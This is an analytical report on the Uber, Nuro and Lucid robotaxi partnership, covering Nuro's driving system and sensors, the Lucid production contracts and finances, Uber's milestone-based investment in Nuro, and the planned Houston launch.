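A patent from Nuro (2021) describes how such a backup could work. The main system analyses the sensor data and sets a path. If following that path would probably cause a collision, the parallel system sends its own instructions to the vehicle. The patent shows that Nuro had worked out the idea, but not that the Gravity uses this version of it or that it works well. The backup's usefulness depends heavily on how independent it is, because if both systems rely on the same mistaken reading of the road, they may make the same mistake.

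Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) for Texas gives the most specific description of a safe stop. Nuro designed its vehicles to keep operating safely after a single fault. After a significant fault, the car turns on its hazard lights and comes to a safe stop. It also stops in heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice, and waits until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control.

That last option is hard to reconcile with Nuro's letter to Senator Markey a month earlier, in which the company said its remote assistants do not drive the cars. But Nuro's safety page also describes human operators taking control remotely when necessary. Perhaps Nuro keeps remote driving for rare cases, such as moving a stopped car out of the way, and does not count this as assistance. The term "safe stop" also doesn't specify where the car ends up, so a car that stops in a live lane in heavy rain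 has followed its instructions even if its passenger may not feel very safe.

### The robotaxi's sensors and computer

The Gravity robotaxi that the partners showed in Las Vegas in January 2026 has cameras, solid-state lidar and radar around its body and in the roof-mounted halo. Cameras capture colours and markings, so they can detect the colour of a traffic signal. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects, including at night. Radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the returning signal, and works better in rain and fog.

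Solid-state lidar has no large spinning part, unlike the units on many earlier test cars. Schwarz said that it was becoming cheaper and more practical, and that radar was becoming detailed enough to do some of what lidar does. Nuro has not settled on a final mix of sensors. By default, it uses all three types unless it can prove that one adds nothing to safety in the conditions where the car will drive.

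Nuro used to make its own lidar and radar because it could not buy suitable ones. It now uses standard automotive sensors from large suppliers, according to Schwarz, although it still advertises a "proprietary sensor suite". Both descriptions could be true if Nuro designs the arrangement and buys the parts. Nuro later replaced a raised arch of sensors on the roof with lower, modular units that it could fit to different vehicles, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The sensors' views overlap all around the car, so losing one should not leave a blind side.

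The computer, Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor, handles perception, prediction and control, according to Parameter. Its Blackwell processor design suits transformers, the type of neural network behind most large AI models. Nvidia supplies the lowest layers of software, including the programs that communicate with the hardware, and Nuro writes everything above the operating system. Schwarz said Nuro was trying not to depend too much on any single chip, but for the Uber service it relies heavily on Nvidia.

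In 2024, NVIDIA also said the next version of the Nuro Driver would have microphones to detect sirens and a system for cleaning dirt off the sensors. These features matter more without a human driver, who would hear an ambulance before seeing it and wipe a dirty windshield.

### Can one system drive any car in any city?

Nuro's licensing business depends on not having to rebuild its driving system for each customer. Nuro says on its company page that it has applied the Nuro Driver to nine vehicle platforms. In its material for carmakers, it also says its AI can adapt to new sensors and new places without re-engineering.

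The claim about vehicles has a sound technical basis. A driving system controls even very different cars through steering, braking and acceleration, and receives a limited set of status and safety signals in return. Nuro keeps its general driving software separate from the small layer that connects it to a particular car. It also trains its perception models on data from the different sensor sets it has used, so that they learn what streets look like rather than the quirks of one camera. Schwarz said the company had got two new vehicles driving autonomously within the past year.

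Still, getting a car to drive itself is an early step, and the count of nine platforms doesn't show how many can operate without a person. In the Texas plan, only the Gravity may drive with nobody aboard. Nuro's Toyota Prius test cars always have a safety operator. Each new car also has its own weight, braking distance and blind spots, so Nuro must test the software and car together again even if it barely changes the software.

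In its *Request for Exemption From the Commercial Registration Requirement for Drivered Pilot Program* (2026), a letter to California's transport regulator, Nuro promised to operate its Priuses and Gravity SUVs identically apart from their registration and licence plates. The promise concerned matters such as insurance, maintenance and operator training, and it applied to trips with a trained operator in every car, so it is not evidence that the software drives both cars equally well.

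Nuro's boldest claim about cities is in the title of *One Model, All Roads* (2026), which announces "zero-shot" autonomy in Tokyo. In machine learning, "zero-shot" means doing a task without training on examples of it, so the title implies driving in Tokyo without first learning from data collected there. Cars in Japan drive on the left, which makes this a much harder test than moving from one Californian suburb to another.

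A good first drive in a new place would suggest that the model has learned something general about roads, but it would not show that the car could do without an operator. A robotaxi company needs to know how its cars will behave over millions of miles, including at the rare junction with a confusing signal. Schwarz's own method requires Nuro to define the conditions in each place and account for local traffic rules. The mapping experiment also supports this caution, since a system that copes well with most streets can still fail at a rebuilt intersection.

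Nuro's software probably transfers to new places better than the evidence of its safety does. A second city should therefore be cheaper for Uber than the first, but the cars can't necessarily start service there right away.

### From groceries at 25 mph to passengers at 45 mph

Nuro often cites its years of driverless operation, which it says began in 2020 and covered three states. Few companies have this experience. Nuro has had to send out vehicles with nobody on board to take over, support them remotely and satisfy regulators. Its delivery vehicles also encountered pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, as robotaxis do.

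But the company's experience comes from quite different kinds of driving.

| Vehicle | Top speed in autonomous use | On board |
|---|---|---|
| R2 delivery vehicle | 25 mph | Goods only |
| Toyota Prius test car | 70 mph | Always a safety operator |
| Gravity with an operator | 70 mph | Safety operator, sometimes with Uber employees |
| Gravity without an operator | 45 mph | Nobody yet |

Nuro ran the R2 without an operator and the Priuses at the speeds of ordinary traffic, but neither vehicle gave it experience of both at once. By September 2024 it had recorded at least a million autonomous miles with what RoboticsTomorrow describes as its fleet of research and development vehicles. Autonomous miles can include those driven with a safety operator ready to prevent a crash, so the total cannot show how the system would have performed alone.

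At higher speeds, the sensors must detect hazards from further away and the software must predict further ahead. A car covers 66 feet per second at 45 mph, compared with 37 feet at 25 mph. Under firm braking, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 97 feet to stop from 45 mph, compared with 30 feet from 25 mph. For a given weight, it also carries more than three times as much energy into a collision at the higher speed, and a Gravity is far heavier than an R2. Nuro started driving at 65 mph only in 2024, in a Prius, and said the purpose was to collect data.

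The absence of passengers may matter even more than the low speed. In a safety blog quoted in *Nuro Perception Stack* (kvynlim, 2026), Nuro said that because its vehicles carried goods, it could put safety ahead of comfort and make them stop more aggressively. If an R2 braked hard for a plastic bag, the worst result on board was probably damaged groceries.

A robotaxi cannot brake as freely as Nuro's delivery vehicles could. A sudden, unnecessary stop can hurt a passenger or cause a rear-end collision, and passengers will not book again if hard stops are frequent. But if engineers set the software's threshold for braking too high, the car may respond too late to a real hazard. Uber's engineers faced the same choice before the Tempe crash and chose to delay braking by one second. Nuro's delivery vehicles could tolerate more false alarms, but its robotaxi system needs perception good enough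 to tell a bag from a child at nearly twice the R2's speed.

Carrying passengers also involves tasks that delivering groceries did not. The car has to find a place where people can get in or out without stepping into traffic. If it breaks down, the passenger may be frightened, ill or tempted to climb out into the road. The supervised employee rides let Nuro practise some of this, but with an operator there to help.

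## The three-way agreement and Lucid's capacity to supply the cars

Nuro no longer makes vehicles, so Uber also needed a carmaker. In July 2025 the three companies announced that Lucid would build Gravity robotaxis exclusively for Uber's network. Uber would invest $300 million in Lucid and aimed to deploy at least 20,000 of the cars over six years in dozens of markets, according to the joint announcement republished by the law firm O'Melveny (2025). Uber or its fleet partners would buy and run the cars. A prototype was already driving itself at Nuro's proving ground in Las Vegas, according to Argus Media's *Uber, Lucid, Nuro partner on EV robotaxi* (2025).

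The robotaxi plan is based on several two-party contracts, although the companies presented it as one programme. Uber and Lucid signed a vehicle production agreement on 16 July 2025, which Lucid filed with the US securities regulator after blacking out many passages. That agreement required Lucid to have a separate contract with Nuro about fitting Nuro's equipment. Uber's investment in Nuro has its own terms. A committee of two people from Uber and two from Lucid meets monthly to oversee the production agreement. Nuro is not a party to that agreement and appoints nobody to the committee.

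### The enlargement of April 2026

In April 2026 Uber agreed to invest another $200 million in Lucid and signed a second production agreement for at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's planned midsize model. Lucid (2026) announced that the two agreements now cover at least 35,000 vehicles.

The 2025 contract let Uber buy another vehicle in place of up to 10,000 of its 20,000 Gravity robotaxis. Uber and Lucid applied this clause to the new order for 25,000 midsize cars, so the total rose by only 15,000, to 35,000. The minimum for the Gravity, the car the partners are now testing, fell by half to 10,000.

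| Term | July 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's investment in Lucid | $300 million | $500 million |
| Minimum number of robotaxis | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Gravity robotaxis | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Midsize robotaxis | None | 25,000 |
| Period for purchases | Six years from the start of Gravity production | For midsize cars, six years from the start of their production |
| Target for series production | Late 2026 | Late 2028 for midsize cars |

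The change probably suits Uber, because the Gravity is an expensive taxi. According to Capital Brief, the Financial Times estimated that the original 20,000 cars would cost roughly $2 billion with Nuro's sensors, or about $100,000 each. Lucid plans to sell the ordinary version of its first midsize SUV, the Cosmos, for less than $50,000. The robotaxi equipment will add to that, but Uber should still pay much less per car.

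### What Uber paid for its shares

Uber bought its first block of Lucid shares at their average market price over the 30 trading days before the July 2025 contract. Lucid issued 13,715,121 shares for the $300 million, or $21.87 each after a reverse split (a merger of existing shares into fewer, more valuable ones). Uber received 24,038,462 shares for the $200 million in April 2026, at $8.32 each, 62% below the price of the first block.

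The two purchases gave Uber nearly 37.8 million shares, or 11.5% of Lucid, according to Stocktwits' *LCID Stock Pops After Hours As Uber Loads Up On More Shares*. The shares soon lost more value. Parameter (2026) reported a closing price of $6.25 around the time of Lucid's first-quarter results, which made the shares Uber had bought for $500 million worth about $236 million.

Each block of Uber's Lucid shares came with an 18-month restriction on transfers. The restriction runs until about March 2027 for the first block and October 2027 for the second, unless an exception applies or Lucid agrees to release the second block earlier.

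Lucid planned to spend the $300 million from Uber's share purchase on designing and engineering the Gravity robotaxi, and on general corporate purposes. It received the money on 4 September (Lucid, 2025), well before it had any production robotaxis to sell. If Uber gets the cars, the investment could therefore be worthwhile even if the shares never recover.

### How binding is the order?

The 2025 contract is firmer than the announcement, in which Uber only "aims" to deploy the cars. Under the contract, Uber and its fleet partners "will purchase" the minimum number. Either company can terminate the contract if the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, becomes bankrupt or stops doing business. The termination clause gives Uber no right to cancel if robotaxis prove unprofitable.

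But the order depends on Lucid continuing to produce the ordinary Gravity, meeting quality thresholds and filling robotaxi orders on time. Uber and Lucid attached similar conditions to the midsize order. For sales outside the United States, Lucid must also obtain and keep the necessary permits.

Lucid may also stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it chooses, and may then stop making the robotaxi version. It would have to give Uber notice and, if Uber asked, negotiate in good faith to extend production. If Lucid could not extend production and Uber was not on course to reach its minimum before production ended, the rest of the minimum would lapse. Uber's supply of Gravity robotaxis therefore depends partly on whether private customers keep buying the ordinary version.

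Even while production continues, Lucid has promised only to use "all commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the production and delivery schedules, which is a weaker duty than a promise to deliver a set number of cars by a set date.

Disputes that the companies' executives cannot resolve must go to confidential arbitration. The arbitrator can award money but cannot order Uber to take cars or Lucid to build them. If Uber bought only 4,000 Gravity robotaxis, for example, Lucid could seek damages. But Lucid blacked out the contract's limits on damages, so it is impossible to say how much breaking the commitment would cost Uber.

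Several other terms of the 2025 contract are undisclosed:

- the price of each car and the ordering terms
- the production and delivery schedules, including the period in which Uber must buy the first 10,000 Gravity robotaxis
- the length of notice before termination or the end of production
- two circumstances in which Uber may reduce its minimum
- the restrictions on Lucid in the part of the contract that covers exclusivity.

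The most important omission from the public version of the contract is the circumstances in which the minimum can be reduced. These could include Nuro failing to make the car drive itself safely or to get permits for driverless service. If the contract does not cover such a failure, Uber and its fleet partners could have to buy thousands of expensive SUVs that they could not use as robotaxis. Given its history in self-driving, Uber probably negotiated protection against this, but the public version does not confirm it.

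### Preparing the car for Nuro's equipment

Lucid adapts the ordinary Gravity to Nuro's specifications for the driving system's hardware and Uber's specifications for its own changes to the vehicle. Lucid buys the driving hardware and installs it at the factory, so Uber does not have to take finished cars apart to add it. Lucid also has to connect Nuro's computer to the systems that control the car's movement and body. Lucid is due to do the work in Arizona, but the contract also allows it to use its factory in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, or another site.

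Lucid inspects and tests each car before it leaves the factory. Lucid must certify that the car meets the safety standards that apply to any new car, and obtain approvals for a human to drive it on public roads. Nuro must show that the car meets the requirements for autonomous driving, and Uber or Nuro must get the permits for it. Nuro sends software updates directly to the cars through a connection that Lucid provides. Lucid does not test these updates and is not liable for defects in them.

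This division is clear when a door seal leaks or the software misreads a traffic light, but less clear when a fault appears only once the car and the driving system operate together. For example, Nuro's computer might send a correct braking command that the car carries out too late. Under the contract, this is an "interoperability issue", and Lucid must help find the cause. The parties then share responsibility for correcting it in proportion to each one's fault.

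Changes to the hardware could also slow production. The contract allows for Nuro's specifications to change during testing, but each revision has to go through a formal process. If Nuro changes its mix of sensors, Lucid may have to alter the car again after setting up the assembly line.

Lucid's standard warranty excludes taxis, and Lucid can void it if an owner uses the car as one. The companies agreed on a modified warranty for the robotaxis but did not disclose the changes. The standard battery coverage ends after eight years or 100,000 miles, and a taxi driven 150 miles a day would reach that distance in less than two years. The modified terms could therefore greatly affect what Uber and its fleet partners pay for repairs.

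By the end of March 2026, Lucid had delivered all the "alpha" vehicles, which are early test prototypes, according to Just Auto. In its second-quarter results, Lucid reported that it had begun delivering production-validation vehicles, which carmakers use to check the design and manufacturing process before series production. Uber and Nuro were testing them in the Bay Area and Houston.

The 2025 contract set a target of late 2026 for series production. The public launch is now due in the first quarter of 2027, which leaves little time to fix a manufacturing problem. Uber could launch with only a few cars, so a slow start at the factory would not necessarily delay the launch, but it would delay the expansion.

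### Can Lucid build enough cars?

Lucid's output fell sharply during 2026. It built 5,500 vehicles in the first quarter, according to Parameter, and 2,954 in the third. Dnistran (2026) reported in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* that the third-quarter figure was 38% lower than the second quarter's, which implies that Lucid built nearly 4,800 vehicles in the second quarter and about 13,200 over the nine months.

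Most of the fall in production was deliberate. Lucid removed one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory in June and concentrated on selling cars it had already built. *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%* (Lambert, 2026) also links the cut to unsold stock. Lucid delivered 3,806 cars in the third quarter, 852 more than it built. These figures show weak demand for its cars and do not suggest the factory has reached its limit.

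The robotaxi order looks manageable by comparison. The table assumes that production starts on the target dates and that Uber spreads each minimum evenly over six years.

| Period | Gravity robotaxis per year | Midsize robotaxis per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 to late 2028 | 1,667 | 0 | 1,667 |
| Late 2028 to late 2032 | 1,667 | 4,167 | 5,833 |
| Late 2032 to late 2034 | 0 | 4,167 | 4,167 |

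At its third-quarter pace, Lucid would build about 11,800 vehicles a year. The Gravity robotaxis would take 14% of that output, and the whole order would take about half of it in the busiest years. At the first-quarter pace of 22,000 vehicles a year, the order would take 27% of output in those years.

Uber won't buy the cars at an even rate, and the undisclosed deadline for the first 10,000 Gravity robotaxis could be much shorter than six years. If it were two years, Lucid would need to build 5,000 a year, or 42% of its annual output at the third-quarter pace. That would still be feasible, especially if Lucid restored the second shift. Uber's order could also help the factory by replacing some of the missing demand from private buyers.

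These totals don't measure how quickly Lucid can fit and check the robotaxi equipment, which adds work beyond building an ordinary Gravity. Supplier problems can also halt production, and they disrupted Lucid's deliveries in February 2026. Still, the Gravity order seems achievable if Lucid stays in business and keeps making the model.

### The midsize delay and the Bolt agreement

The midsize order is much less certain because Lucid has not yet started series production of the ordinary car, the Cosmos. It had planned to start in late 2026. In August it disclosed a delay to the second half of 2027, and its chief executive, Silvio Napoli, repeated the new date in November, according to Potter in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser*. Pilot production, in which a carmaker builds small numbers to test the process, had entered its final phase.

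Uber and Lucid set their late 2028 target for the midsize robotaxi before Lucid disclosed this delay. At that time they could expect about two years between the ordinary car and the robotaxi version, but the gap is now about 12 to 18 months. Late 2028 remains possible because Lucid can do some of the robotaxi engineering before the Cosmos goes on sale, but Lucid has less time to fix faults in the new model before adapting it for driverless use.

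This delay affects Uber's plan to expand with a cheaper car, but it does not threaten the first services in the Bay Area and Houston, which will use the Gravity. Midsize vehicles make up 71% of the combined minimum, so a long delay would leave Uber with a much smaller fleet or a more expensive one.

In September 2026 Lucid found another customer for robotaxis based on the same platform. The European ride-hailing company Bolt agreed to deploy at least 25,000 of them across Europe, according to *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026). The companies will develop the vehicle together and expect to use Nvidia's Hyperion architecture for autonomous driving. Bolt will set the vehicle, software and safety requirements, and it intends to own and operate the fleet.

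Lucid's shares rose on the news, but the agreement contained no firm order, as Holloway (2026) pointed out in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of future sales than Uber's contract, even though Uber's contract has conditions.

A firm order from Bolt would help Uber by spreading the cost of developing the midsize robotaxi over more cars and giving Lucid another reason to finish it. But Lucid would need to supply about 50,000 vehicles to two competing ride-hailing companies. If both wanted deliveries at the same time, Lucid would have to increase production or make one of them wait.

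### Who is paying to keep Lucid going?

Lucid depends on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which controls a majority of its shares through an affiliate. When Uber added its $200 million in April 2026, PIF's affiliate agreed to buy $550 million of convertible preferred stock, which it can exchange for ordinary shares under certain conditions. These two investments and a $300 million sale of ordinary shares raised $1.05 billion for Lucid, the trade site WardsAuto reported.

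PIF got better protection than Uber. PIF's preferred stock accumulates a dividend of 9% a year and ranks ahead of ordinary shares if Lucid is liquidated. Uber bought ordinary shares, so it would be paid only after Lucid had repaid its lenders and paid PIF what it owed on the preferred stock.

PIF's affiliate is also one of those lenders. It provided a $750 million loan facility in August 2024 and increased it to about $2 billion in November 2025 and about $2.5 billion in April 2026. The April changes also removed a requirement for Lucid to keep a minimum level of liquidity (cash and other readily available funds, including unused credit).

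Lucid needed the help, as its reported liquidity fell from $4.7 billion after the April fundraising to $3.0 billion at the end of June. In November PIF increased the loan by another $1.75 billion, bringing liquidity to $3.75 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Without the increase, Lucid would have had about $2 billion.

Lucid used 30% less cash in the third quarter than in the previous quarter (Lucid, 2026). Cutting production helps save cash for a while, because the company spends less on parts and sells cars it has already built, but Lucid cannot keep doing this if it wants to grow. Its revenue of $350 million was also about 12% below analysts' expectations.

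Lucid expects its current funding to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. That should cover the first Gravity robotaxis, the planned Houston launch and, if there is no further delay, the start of Cosmos production. The money would run out about a year before the midsize robotaxi is due. PIF has repeatedly provided more funding and has a large investment to protect, so it will probably provide more again. Until it does, Lucid has no assured funding for the period when it is supposed to start building most of Uber's cars.

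## Uber's commitment of nearly $500 million to Nuro

Outsiders depend on one Reuters article, published on 3 June 2026, for most details of Uber's commitment to Nuro. Nuro is private and, unlike the publicly traded Lucid, does not have to file its main contracts with the securities regulator. Lucid's filings make Uber's purchases of its shares easy to trace.

### What Reuters reported

Reuters cited two unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the matter, and both companies declined to comment. The sources also said Uber had made a second, previously undisclosed investment in Nuro that was significantly larger than its first.

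The total has three parts.

| Part of the commitment | Size | Paid by 3 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Nuro's $203 million round, at a $6 billion valuation | Less than $97 million | Yes |
| Follow-on investment | Significantly larger than the first | Apparently, since Reuters described it as already made |
| Milestone payments | Undisclosed | Some of them, according to one source |

The $97 million limit on Uber's investment in the round follows from Nuro's August 2025 announcement. Nuro had raised the first $106 million by April from investors including T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, Tiger Global, Greylock Partners and XN. Uber's deal with Nuro dates from July, so Uber almost certainly joined in the second instalment, of $97 million, alongside Nvidia, Baillie Gifford, Icehouse Ventures, Kindred Ventures and Pledge Ventures. At least about $400 million of Uber's commitment must therefore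 be outside the round. Reuters also names SoftBank among Nuro's backers.

The total is credible because both sources gave it and it fits what the companies had already disclosed. In July 2025 Uber promised a "multi-hundred-million dollar" investment, according to The American Bazaar, and a month later Nuro confirmed that the money depended on a schedule of development and commercial milestones. A figure of $500 million is well within "multi-hundred-million", although The Next Web (2026) called it a bigger bet than Uber's public language had suggested.

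The details of the milestones are less certain because only one of the two sources described them. The three parts are also not clearly separated. Nuro's announcement included part of Uber's conditional commitment in the August round, so Uber's first investment may also have depended on a milestone.

Some outlets lost these distinctions. Carscoops wrote in its headline that Uber was pouring $500 million into Nuro, although it explained in the article that the money came in stages. Vimal also treated promised money as paid. Rallies' *Uber Commits Nearly $500M to Nuro with Milestones for Driverless Testing* made a bigger mistake by crediting Uber with the entire $203 million round and subtracting that from $500 million to get $297 million of conditional money. At least $106 million of the round came from other investors, and the subtraction also leaves out the follow-on investment. Quartz (2026)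 kept the three parts separate.

### How much had Uber paid by June?

The Reuters article doesn't give enough information to work out the answer. The table below shows three invented splits of a $490 million commitment, in millions of dollars. Each is consistent with the sources, who said that the follow-on is much larger than the first investment and that Uber has released some of the milestone money.

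| Invented example | Share of the round | Follow-on | All milestone payments | Milestone payments released | Total paid by June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 350 | 50 | 190 |
| B | 60 | 200 | 230 | 60 | 320 |
| C | 90 | 300 | 100 | 40 | 430 |

In example A, Uber has paid 39% of its commitment and could still withhold $300 million if Nuro fails. In example C, it has paid 88% and could withhold only $60 million. The same news story would fit both examples, though they are very different deals for Uber. The examples also assume that Uber paid for the follow-on investment all at once, which may not be true.

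Uber's financial reports give little information about its investment in Nuro. Uber's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter mentions Nuro only as the supplier of the driving system for the cars Uber agreed to buy from Lucid. The filing records $332 million spent on shares in private companies during the quarter. Uber (2026) reported another $175 million in its second-quarter results, bringing the half-year total to $507 million.

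That total covers every private company in which Uber bought shares, and Uber also invests in businesses such as vehicle fleet operators. It excludes anything Uber paid Nuro in 2025. So although the total is close to $500 million, it doesn't show how much Uber paid Nuro, but the quarterly figures do set an upper limit for each quarter. For instance, if Uber paid for a $300 million follow-on in a single quarter of 2026, as in example C, it must have done so in the first quarter.

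These limits apply only if Uber bought shares directly. Uber has also lent money to unnamed companies through convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares when certain events occur. It spent $187 million on notes of all kinds in the first quarter, which could include some of its funding for Nuro.

Uber's silence on the amount is not especially suspicious, because the full commitment to Nuro would be less than 1% of Uber's total assets, which were $65.8 billion at the end of June.

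### The milestones and Nuro's progress

Reuters' source said that Nuro had met the first few milestones on time and that this had released some of Uber's money. The source did not describe those milestones but was more specific about the remaining ones.

| Milestone | Expected date in June 2026 | Publicly reached by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First few, not described | Already met | Only on the word of Reuters' source |
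| Testing without a driver | Later in 2026 | Yes, announced on 24 November |
| Carrying passengers in the driverless cars | End of 2026 | No |
| Expanding the service | 2027 | No; public launch planned for the first quarter |

Nuro began the driverless tests within the expected period. The passenger milestone looks more doubtful, because in late November the partners were still promising driverless rides for employees in the coming months. Whether Nuro meets it may depend on how the contract defines a passenger. Nuro could meet the target with a few rides before the new year if Uber's employees count, but it will almost certainly miss the date if the contract requires members of the public.

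Reaching a milestone in public does not prove that Uber paid Nuro. A contract usually defines a milestone much more precisely than a news story does, and might require a certain number of driverless miles, a minimum number of cars or a completed safety case. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) noted that there were no figures for the fleet, trips or distance in this phase of testing, so outsiders cannot compare the tests with such a threshold. Uber may also have time to check the evidence before it pays.

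Uber could also waive a target that Nuro narrowly missed, or move the date and pay later. It has good reason to be flexible, since withholding money might delay its own robotaxi service. The penalty for a missed milestone is undisclosed, and Nuro might lose the payment permanently or receive it later.

### What share of Nuro would the money buy?

A $500 million investment would give Uber about 7.8% of Nuro if Uber bought all its shares at the price set in the August 2025 round. Nuro's $6 billion valuation is "post-money", so it includes the cash from that round but not Uber's later investments. Those would pay for new shares and raise the valuation to about $6.4 billion at the same share price. Dividing $500 million by $6 billion gives 8.3%, which slightly overstates the stake because it leaves out the new shares.

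The price of the later shares could matter much more. Suppose Uber put $80 million into the August round for 1.3% of Nuro, then invested $420 million at a new price. Uber would end up with about 6% of Nuro if the new post-money valuation were $9 billion, or nearly 12% if it were $4 billion. Both valuations are hypothetical, and the price of the actual follow-on is not public.

Uber's real stake may differ for several other reasons:

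- Uber will not have paid the full $500 million if Nuro misses milestones.
- Nuro may issue shares to other investors or to employees, which would shrink Uber's percentage.
- The agreement may give Uber notes or options on shares instead of ordinary stock.
- Some of the money may not buy shares at all. Reuters called the milestone payments "additional funding", which could include payment for engineering work.

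A stake of around 8% would not normally let Uber control Nuro. But investors can negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale, and neither company has disclosed whether Uber has any.

The $6 billion valuation was 30% below Nuro's 2021 peak of $8.6 billion. A Nuro spokesperson told Reuters in August 2025 that the fall reflected broader market conditions, and many startups that had raised money in the 2021 boom were indeed accepting lower valuations. But Nuro had also cut staff twice and given up its main product since 2021, so its own difficulties probably contributed. Uber benefited from the fall, because each dollar it invested in that round bought 43% more of the company than it would have at the peak.

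### Why pay by milestone?

Investing in Nuro appeals to Uber because it risks less money than running its own self-driving unit, ATG, did. By 2020 ATG was spending about $500 million a year, which Uber and its co-investors had to cover whether or not the cars improved. Uber's entire commitment to Nuro is about the same as one year of that spending, and Uber can keep some of the money if Nuro fails.

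Paying in stages limits how much an investor can lose if a developer's tests fail. Suppose Uber is willing to invest $300 million in a developer that it thinks has a 60% chance of completing driverless tests, and the shares become worthless if the tests fail. If Uber pays everything at the start, it could lose $300 million. If it instead pays $100 million at the start and $200 million after successful tests, it would lose only $100 million if they fail. Its expected payment also falls to $220 million, because there is a 40% chance that it never makes the second payment.

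The developer takes on the risk that the investor avoids. In this example, it has a 40% chance of ending up $200 million short just after failing its most important test, when other investors would be least willing to help. It might accept anyway because it is more confident than the investor, or because a promise of money on known terms is better than raising a new round each year. It might also demand a higher share price in return.

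Milestones also let Uber influence what Nuro works on first. Uber lacked that influence over Aurora, which put driverless trucks ahead of robotaxis after buying ATG. Nuro could likewise work on delivery vehicles or privately owned cars, but payments for carrying passengers and expanding the service give it a strong reason to finish Uber's robotaxi instead.

The Next Web took the arrangement as a sign that Uber believes Nuro will deliver but wants proof before paying more. That may be true, but milestone payments are weak evidence of confidence, because an investor with serious doubts would want them even more.

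The payments can also create bad incentives. A company that earns a large payment for removing the safety operator before the end of the year has a reason to do it too early. The contract may guard against this by also requiring evidence of safety, and Uber has little interest in rushing Nuro because another fatal crash would hurt it badly. The partners' decision to move the public launch from 2026 to 2027 offers some reassurance that they will miss a deadline if they are not ready. Still, nobody outside the companies can check whether Nuro is paid for driving safely or only for driving without an operator.

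Nuro also depends on others to meet the targets. It cannot expand the service in 2027 unless Lucid delivers enough cars and regulators grant the necessary permits. Nuro could therefore lose funding or receive it late because of another company's delay, unless its contract makes an exception.

### How long the money could last

Reuters described the funding as crucial "runway" for Nuro, meaning the time a company has before it runs out of cash. Nuro does not publish its spending, but ATG provides a rough comparison. ATG had about 1,200 employees and spent about $500 million a year, or around $417,000 per employee. At that rate Nuro, which had about 1,009 employees in January 2026, would spend $420 million a year, and Uber's full commitment would last about 14 months.

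This estimate could easily be wrong by half. Nuro no longer pays to manufacture vehicles, and it may have income from licensing. On the other hand, engineers and computing may cost more than they did in 2020, and preparing a public service adds expenses that ATG never had. Still, the comparison suggests that Uber's money will fund Nuro for a year or two, and that Nuro will need substantial revenue or another large investment soon after the planned public launch in the Bay Area.

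The timing of the payments matters as much as their total. Nuro has to pay its engineers every month, so it needs enough cash from other sources to reach each milestone. It has probably already spent most of the money from its earlier rounds on the delivery business and previous versions of its software.

Uber's backing may also help Nuro raise money from other investors, because it shows that a company with a huge ride-hailing network intends to use Nuro's driving system. That matters more than a promising demonstration. Investors could also check Nuro's progress against the milestones, although Nuro would need to show them the confidential terms.

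### What dependence on Uber may cost Nuro

Uber is now Nuro's most important customer and a major source of its funding. These roles give Uber conflicting interests when the two companies negotiate the price of the Nuro Driver. If Uber owned 8% of Nuro and Nuro raised Uber's fees by $10 million a year, Uber would pay the full increase, but its share of Nuro's additional profit would be only $800,000 before tax. Uber would therefore gain far more from low fees than from Nuro's profits, as long as the fees were high enough for Nuro to survive.

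Nuro is in a weak position to resist Uber. Uber produced more than $10 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026 and has agreements with over a dozen robotaxi developers. It also plans to spend $10 billion on robotaxis, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). If the partnership ended, one of Uber's programmes would be set back, while Nuro would lose its only announced large robotaxi service and possibly some of the money it was counting on. If Uber withheld a payment, other investors would probably also see it as a warning, even if the cause was a minor contract dispute.

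The relationship could also deter other customers. A rival ride-hailing company might hesitate to share its plans or vehicle data with a supplier that Uber partly owns, or worry that Uber would get new features first. Nuro could reduce this concern with strict confidentiality rules, and a minority shareholder does not automatically see customer data. Carmakers selling to private buyers should worry less, since they do not compete directly with Uber for passengers.

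Nvidia also has overlapping roles, as a Nuro shareholder and the supplier of the Nuro Driver's computer. But moving the software to another computer, though difficult, would probably be easier for Nuro than replacing the passengers Uber provides.

Nuro is looking for more customers. It has opened an office near Munich, close to some of Europe's largest carmakers, to support engineering, operations and work with partners. A large contract with one of those carmakers would strengthen Nuro's position when it next negotiates with Uber. But Nuro would have to adapt its system to another vehicle while its engineers are still trying to launch the first robotaxi service.

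## The plan for Houston in 2027

On 17 June 2026, Uber, Nuro, and Lucid announced that they plan to launch the robotaxi service in Houston in mid-2027. Houston is the only place outside the Bay Area for which they have set a launch date, and Uber's remaining payments to Nuro depend partly on expanding the service in 2027. At the time of the announcement, Nuro was already testing in Houston around the clock, with a safety operator in each car. As in the Bay Area, passengers will be able to book only through Uber.

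An Uber spokesperson declined to say how many cars the service would have, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo*. Uber also put off naming the fleet partner that will help run the cars. The announcement did not include fares or a map of the service area.

### Why Houston?

The companies said they chose Houston for its size, the variety of trips people take there, its clear regulations and Nuro's experience in the city. Houston is the fourth-largest city in the United States, and Uber already has detailed records of where its customers travel in the city.

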